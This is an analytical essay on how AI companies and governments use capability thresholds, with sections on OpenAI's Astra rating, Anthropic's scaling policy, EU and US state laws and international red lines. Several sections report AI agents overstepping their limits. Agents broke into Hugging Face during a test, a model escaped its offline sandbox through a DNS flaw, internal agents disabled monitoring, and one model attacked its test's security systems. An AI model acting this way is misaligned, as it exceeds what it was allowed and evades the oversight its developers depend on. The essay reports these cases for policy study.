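On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

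OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these workloads were still paused on 18 August, and that the company was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI already required automated monitoring of training and tests in which its strongest models used tools. Because of the 7 August decision, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

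This crossing shows most directly how a threshold can redirect money and staff, because OpenAI reports the date of the decision and the extra monitoring that followed from it. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, and if it had waited for the final rating, it would have worked on Astra for more than three weeks under weaker controls.

OpenAI gave Astra its final rating on 1 September. The main evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, in a separate test, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. These results cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" systems and to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI chose the higher rating even though it could have used this gap to argue for the lower one.

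OpenAI released Astra two days later, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders. In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Much therefore depends on the other safeguards, such as the classifiers and the closer monitoring of accounts that look risky.

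The "Critical" rating triggers certain duties, and those duties did take effect, though someone who expected the rating to stop work might see this as a failure. OpenAI could meet the duties within four weeks partly because it had been building cyber safeguards since the High rating in February. The seven months between the two ratings served as a safety margin, though OpenAI could not have known in February how long it would last.

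### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The company behind Astra's release thought it could meet the requirements in time, but Anthropic had to consider what it would do if it couldn't. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

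The difficulty of measurement was one of the reasons. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act. It found instead that models approached a threshold without clearly passing it. Anthropic could add safeguards to address its own doubts, but it could not expect others to accept large costs because of them. Players in the laboratory games also contributed less when the threshold was uncertain.

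Anthropic also cites the political climate, in which governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety in the United States had made little progress. It adds that the higher safety levels called for protection that one company might be unable to provide. Its example is a security standard from the research organisation RAND, intended to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the standard impossible to meet at present and unlikely to be met without help from national security agencies. A developer that promised to pause until it met such a standard might have to pause indefinitely. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

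Competition made the promise harder to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is understandable for one company, because a pause might only let a less careful developer take the lead. But if three equally advanced developers all follow this rule, none will pause because none has a significant lead, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

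The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to release and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He credits the company with withdrawing the commitment openly, which he prefers to breaking it silently or changing the policy just before a release. Karnofsky defends the change by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding and said that people should hold the company to it.

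Both accounts can be accurate, since employees may have made promises that went beyond the text. But rivals, customers and governments now know that Anthropic may withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, so they have less reason to rely on its future commitments when making their own plans.

### Dated goals in place of a pause

Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but isn't bound to meet. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The system had to match or exceed everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the January 2027 deadline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after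 a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

This goal is about the strength of a safeguard, which is easier to test than the danger of a model. Anthropic can count the flaws that its own system and the bounty hunters each find, and staff have a deadline whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The goal also fits Karnofsky's advice that goals should be ambitious but achievable. But nothing happens if Anthropic misses the deadline, so it could release a more dangerous model before the work is finished.

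### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic crossed its next threshold, for automated research, in November 2026. Under its policy, an observed or expected doubling in the pace of the company's own research can meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed over three versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.
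- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the statement in the filing, which concerns the company's future research rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The news may have appeared in a prospectus because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

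Outside estimates were very close to the cutoff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR's reviewers agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold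 by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes from the public evidence that the crossing had happened by November.

No available measurement can separate 1.97 from 2. Anthropic acted on a forecast, so it didn't have to wait for proof. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

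Anthropic changed its conduct within three weeks. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that dozens of employees had moved to security, safeguards and alignment (the work of making AI behave as intended), and that more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei credited the delay with helping staff find and fix over 18,000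 security issues.

The waiting period addresses the danger the threshold describes, but its effect may be modest. METR learned of three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If work on each model could not begin until the previous one was available to help, a two-week wait would stretch the cycle from six weeks to eight and slow progress by a quarter. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which would cut the pace by 59 to 68 percent if work again had to wait for each new model.

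It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay and describes it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety. The timing fits a response to the threshold, but also his broader campaign for the whole industry to slow down, which he began in September, two months before Anthropic announced that the threshold had been crossed.

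Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. In Karnofsky's terms, the promise includes an action (the "then") but no testable condition that would trigger it (the "if").

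### What stopped work at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The breach and the Astra ratings came so close together that their effects are easy to confuse. The table separates the two causes as far as OpenAI's statements allow, and adds two stoppages from September.

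| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Resumed case by case | Incident: Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Incident, with the early evidence about Astra as a further reason |
| Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold |
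| Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August until each workload complied | Threshold |
| Parts of Astra's release | Several weeks | Mainly threshold |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident: a model in training reached the internet on 20 September |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Another test: the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

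Some of these labels are judgments. In August, OpenAI gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but two weeks later it described the two-week pause as a response to the breach. The September incident is easier to label. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a research model used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get around barriers meant to keep it offline.

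The incidents stopped a wider range of work than the threshold alone did. Nobody had to decide whether the agents could break into a company, because they had already done it. Incidents focus effort, but only after somebody has been harmed, so relying on them is tolerable for breaches that a company can repair but a poor plan for epidemics.

Tahiti Infos reports that since July Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, so far without significant consequences.

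### Why the thresholds didn't catch the breach

At the time of the breach, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical. Its framework required safeguards before the release of a High model, but required OpenAI to minimise the risk during development only once a model was rated Critical. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that did not use the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

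Good elicitation requires weakening a model's refusals and giving it tools, so the test may be the most dangerous thing anyone does with the model before release. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning and staff use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

The rating may also have been too low. The second definition of Critical covers a model that devises and carries out an attack from a general goal, and the agents came close to that when they broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked. Whether they met the definition depends on two points that OpenAI's wording doesn't settle: whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target, and whether the work of 700 agents is good evidence of what one model can do.

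OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not whether it tends to stay within authorised limits. After the breach, OpenAI built a simulation of the hacking test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Sol therefore did worse in the simulation, even though Astra is the more dangerous of the two by a threshold on cyber ability. OpenAI designed the simulation and ran it on its own models, so the result is only modest evidence that Astra behaves well elsewhere, but it is enough to show that a company needs to measure both capability and behaviour.

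A company could set thresholds for behaviour too, such as refusing to release any model that acts beyond its authority in more than one test in a thousand. But a rate measured in simulation may not hold in real use, particularly if the model can distinguish the two. Zero violations in 100 tests would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which is far too high for a system that performs millions of tasks.

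OpenAI has since moved towards rules that apply regardless of a model's rating. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published a week after the September incident, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its ideal is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. ITHome reports that frontier training environments will have no live internet connection, and that staff can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of giving the order.

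A duty to make a safety case for every frontier run does not depend on measuring ability correctly, so it would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Someone still has to decide which runs count as frontier, and the duty takes more work because the company must also make the case for runs that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, since new abilities can emerge in unexpected ways.

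### Companies that grade themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, tested Astra against it, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. Anthropic revised its policy, decided when it had met the new threshold and chose what to publish about the decision. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game, and thinks such reports are good only as long as the people writing them respect their purpose.

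Outside reviewers improve on this, within limits that the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own internal report as evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The November investigation went much deeper, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative.

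The record also includes only the crossings that companies noticed and announced. It omits any that a developer's tests missed, so it probably makes thresholds look more reliable than they are. It also makes the companies that disclose the most look the most accident-prone, which gives the others a reason to disclose less.

The main limitation of this evidence is the lack of a comparison group. We can't observe what OpenAI would have done with Astra if it had no Preparedness Framework. The closest comparison is between Astra and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which both have exceptional cyber abilities. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic had no formal one, but both companies restricted access. This suggests alarming test results can lead to caution even without a formal threshold, at least in a company that already has people looking for them. However, the two companies may share a culture,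 and each knew what the other was doing.

Anthropic's current policy can also be roughly compared with its old one. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, so the commitment wasn't necessary for a delay of that length. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were adequate, however long that took, whereas now it will decide in January whether it is satisfied.

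## What governments have done with thresholds

Governments have left most of these judgments to the companies. Most government thresholds determine which developers have duties, and those developers choose how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The table compares the main laws and orders. The state laws impose their full duties only on developers that have passed the compute cutoff and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

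| Regime | Quantity | Cutoff | Main duty | Who measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | Developer; the Commission can check | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US order 14110 | Training compute | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological models) | Report training, security and test results | Developer | Revoked January 2025 |
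| California SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, and register with a state office | Developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same, and hire an independent auditor every year | Developer; the auditor checks compliance | Takes effect January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
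| US order 14409 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Classified | None; developers may give the government early access | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signed June 2026, voluntary |

President Biden's order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Only two models exceeded its cutoff of 10^26 FLOP even three months after President Trump revoked it, so the order had little chance to direct anyone's attention. Three states have since adopted the same cutoff, perhaps partly because it was already familiar, which is how Schelling's focal points work. But the revocation weakens the case that thresholds encourage early preparation, because a company won't spend years preparing for a threshold that it expects the next president to remove.

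### What 10^25 FLOP does in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for harm on a scale that could affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff as posing systemic risk after considering its test results, number of users and other evidence.

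The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer above 10^25 FLOP and on the regulator below it. This is a reasonable use of compute as a crude proxy, since either side can correct the status of models that the threshold misclassifies. Corrections are more likely above the threshold, because a developer with a harmless large model has a strong incentive to say so, whereas the Commission has to notice a dangerous small model before it can designate it.

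A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will cross it, so the Commission may hear about a model months before anyone can test it. The Commission can also change the cutoff without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This matters because the cutoff becomes less meaningful as training methods improve.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used 10^23 FLOP to make that model better at hacking would be far below this threshold, although its version might be much more dangerous than Meta's.

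### The Code of Practice

Above the cutoff, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify what level of ability is unacceptable. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply. A company that signs it describes levels of ability, called systemic risk tiers, and explains at which tier the risk would become unacceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the company's models can already do. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

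The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in testing and for safeguards that turn out to be weaker than expected. It doesn't set the size of the margin, which could vary widely, since the starting points in the earlier calculation ranged from 6 to 59 percent of the dangerous level.

Companies must also estimate when they will build a model that passes the highest tier their existing models have reached. This is probably the Code's best answer to uncertain timing. Even if the forecast is wrong, managers have to discuss the date, and the Commission's AI Office gets some notice of where it will need expert staff. The AI Office also receives the companies' frameworks, so it can see whether two developers have set the same tier at very different levels of ability. The Code therefore makes thresholds easier to compare, but they can still differ because each company sets its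 own tiers.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it. Most of the leading American developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it has probably had more effect on what a regulator can ask of them than on the frameworks.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine a developer for ignoring these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to show much about how developers will respond.

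### Models that nobody outside the company can use

According to OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model played the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026) cites this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, which asks whether the AI Act covers models used only inside a company. She concludes that it may, and that developers can't assume it doesn't.

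The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against covering models that a developer uses only internally. Most of a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the European market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer could argue that a model it never sells has never reached the market. But the preamble exempts purely internal use only if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. If a company uses an unreleased model to code or train its next product, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to that product.

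The exclusion is reasonable for small experiments, which would be tedious to report and rarely hurt anyone, but it makes less sense for the largest developers, whose unreleased models are often their most capable. If the Commission accepts the narrow reading, a company could train a model past 10^25 FLOP, use it for months to speed up its own research, and have no duty to reduce the risk until it decided to put the model on the market. The state laws avoid this problem by explicitly covering internal use.

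### A capability threshold that only the government can see

Among the regimes in the table, only order 14409 has the government decide how capable a model must be to be covered. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, was signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Developers and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order states that none of this authorises a licence or any other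 mandatory approval.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates a significant review process and is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. An agency that already has staff, tests and a working relationship with developers could enforce a later law much sooner than one starting from nothing.

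The order has no public definition of a covered model and doesn't require anyone outside the government to check the NSA's work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, assess the models first. The agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

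There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published set of hacking tasks would soon end up in training data, and developers could tune a model to score just below the cutoff, as some French firms stop at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50. The NSA may also want to test models on weaknesses it can't reveal. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the general level of ability that concerns it.

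A secret threshold can focus the people who run the tests and the developers who receive the results, but it gives little guidance to anyone else. A start-up can't work backwards from the threshold to decide when to hire a security team. Rivals can't tell whether a competitor released a covered model without telling the government, so the threshold doesn't assure a company that the others are holding back too. Hospitals and banks that are not trusted partners don't learn that they have a few months to fix their systems. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so more people could receive them, but officials decide who does.

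Because participation is voluntary, the government also has the least influence over developers who would rather not know what tests would show. It can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but only after release, when it is too late for early access to help.

The length of the review was a compromise. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the review from 90 days to 30. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a 90-day review would have used up 43 to 75 percent of that lead before trusted partners received the model, while a 30-day review uses 14 to 25 percent. The shorter review gives the government less time to test but leaves the partners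 more time to prepare.

### Laws that make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 takes a different approach to the difficulty of measurement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they define and assess their capability thresholds, and then follow it. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical knowledge, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write better rules later. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

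The framework must address catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or which test results should cause concern, so two companies can set very different thresholds and both comply fully.

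SB 53 settles some of the arguments about counting compute. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a developer can't leave them out to stay under 10^26 FLOP. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". A company that downloads a large model and gives it a small amount of dangerous training therefore seems to fall outside the law, much as it does in Europe.

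By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Any change requires the legislature to act, which makes the cutoff slower to correct than the EU's.

A company may also change its own thresholds. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently raise a threshold, release a model that the old version would have held back, and publish its justification up to a month later. A false or misleading justification would break the law unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. These requirements should deter blatant evasion more than a gradual loosening of the standard.

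California's penalties are small. A violation costs at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The smallest company with the full set of duties takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours, and one with $10 billion a year takes it in in less than an hour. The EU could fine the larger company $300 million. California can count several violations separately, but the publicity of a lawsuit will usually matter more to a developer than the fine.

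New York and Illinois have largely copied this design. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York and California laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that crosses the threshold for a large developer must also register with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay the office's operating costs.

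Illinois adds a yearly audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the version of the bill that the state senate passed, in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties and how well its internal controls work. The audit will make it harder for a company to ignore its own threshold, but an auditor could still approve a company that follows a threshold set much too high.

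Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an emerging patchwork. The states agree closely on which companies to regulate and what those companies must publish, but they have not created a shared expectation about when a model is too dangerous to release.

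### When a company and its critics read the threshold differently

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

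OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only if a model with a High cyber rating can also act independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

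OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't prove that the safeguards were unnecessary. They disagreed partly about who bears the burden of proof, which neither the framework nor SB 53 settled. When Nolan asked, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

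The dispute points to a weakness in laws that can penalize a company for breaking its own framework. The company's lawyers will prefer wording that is hard to break. A precise threshold helps engineers and outside critics, but it also creates more ways to violate the framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, while New York requires it to do so "in detail", so New York's regulator may have a better basis for rejecting a vague document.

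The Hugging Face breach has since led to stronger action. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and, around the end of the month, served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

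Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he challenges. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Both of Bonta's claims rest on laws that apply to ordinary businesses. If the court decides the case under those laws, it could punish carelessness without ruling on whether any model had crossed a threshold, and it would leave the meaning of SB 53 as unclear as before.

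SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count as "critical safety incidents" only if they kill or injure someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nothing suggests that the breach caused a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category covers a model that, outside a test meant to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' behaviour fits. Behaviour that OpenAI disclosed later may fit better. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring.

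OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The breach also strengthens the case for attaching duties to the company as a whole. Many of the precautions that failed at OpenAI, such as monitoring and the isolation of its test systems, were organisation-wide and would have applied to any model it trained. A law that applies only once a particular model reaches a threshold may not require such precautions before then, and may require them only for that model. Duties on the developer can cover research models, hundreds of agents working together and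 new training methods that no threshold yet accounts for.

Developers are also easier to identify than dangerous models. A company's revenue appears in audited accounts and changes slowly, while a model's measured ability can depend on two settings in a test harness. A developer can't avoid the state laws by splitting into smaller firms, because the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together. Few companies would give up sales to stay below $500 million in revenue when the extra duties are mostly writing a framework and following it.

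Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however, and it lags behind a model's development. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and makes its first $600 million of sales in 2027. It becomes a large developer under the state laws only in 2028. Until then it must publish basic facts about any model it releases, avoid misleading statements and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York's original bill would have covered this company earlier, because it defined a large developer by spending on computation. The state switched to revenue to match California.

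California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing those risks might require another law. DeepSeek-V3 suggests why, since it needed far less computation than earlier leading models.

Regulating developers allows a regulator to require security, monitoring and honest reporting from the largest companies without determining what each model can do. Stronger measures, such as holding back a release, still need some judgment about what the model can do, since few people would want harmless products restricted just because the company is large. The state laws already combine the two approaches by using compute and revenue to select the company, and the company's own capability thresholds to decide what happens to the model. Their weakness is that the state has no say in those thresholds.

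### International limits and red lines

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. They included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the leading American companies. Four more companies joined later. The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published one, up from three when the Seoul summit began but well short of the twenty that had signed.

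At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. China took part in the Seoul meetings but didn't sign the ministers' statement. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

The companies' promise had more lasting effects than the ministers'. According to the preamble to California's SB 53, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but their reporting was inconsistent. The law made the practice compulsory for large developers. A voluntary commitment can help lead to a law by showing that companies can comply.

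Campaigners for "red lines" want governments to agree on limits that no AI system may exceed. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The signatories included Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. The same week, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

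Red lines that forbid an ability are as hard to measure as any other capability threshold. Mythos Preview can take over a small simulated company network without human help, so it might already have crossed the Beijing group's line on cyberattacks. One could argue that it hasn't, because nobody was guarding the network and the attack did no real harm. Anthropic responded by restricting access to the model, which treats the red line as a trigger for safeguards rather than a ceiling that should have kept the company from building the model at all.

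Governments can agree more easily on how people may use AI than on capability thresholds. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to measure a model's abilities to accept this, because the limit applies to a chain of command. Compliance is still difficult to verify because each country keeps its launch procedures secret.

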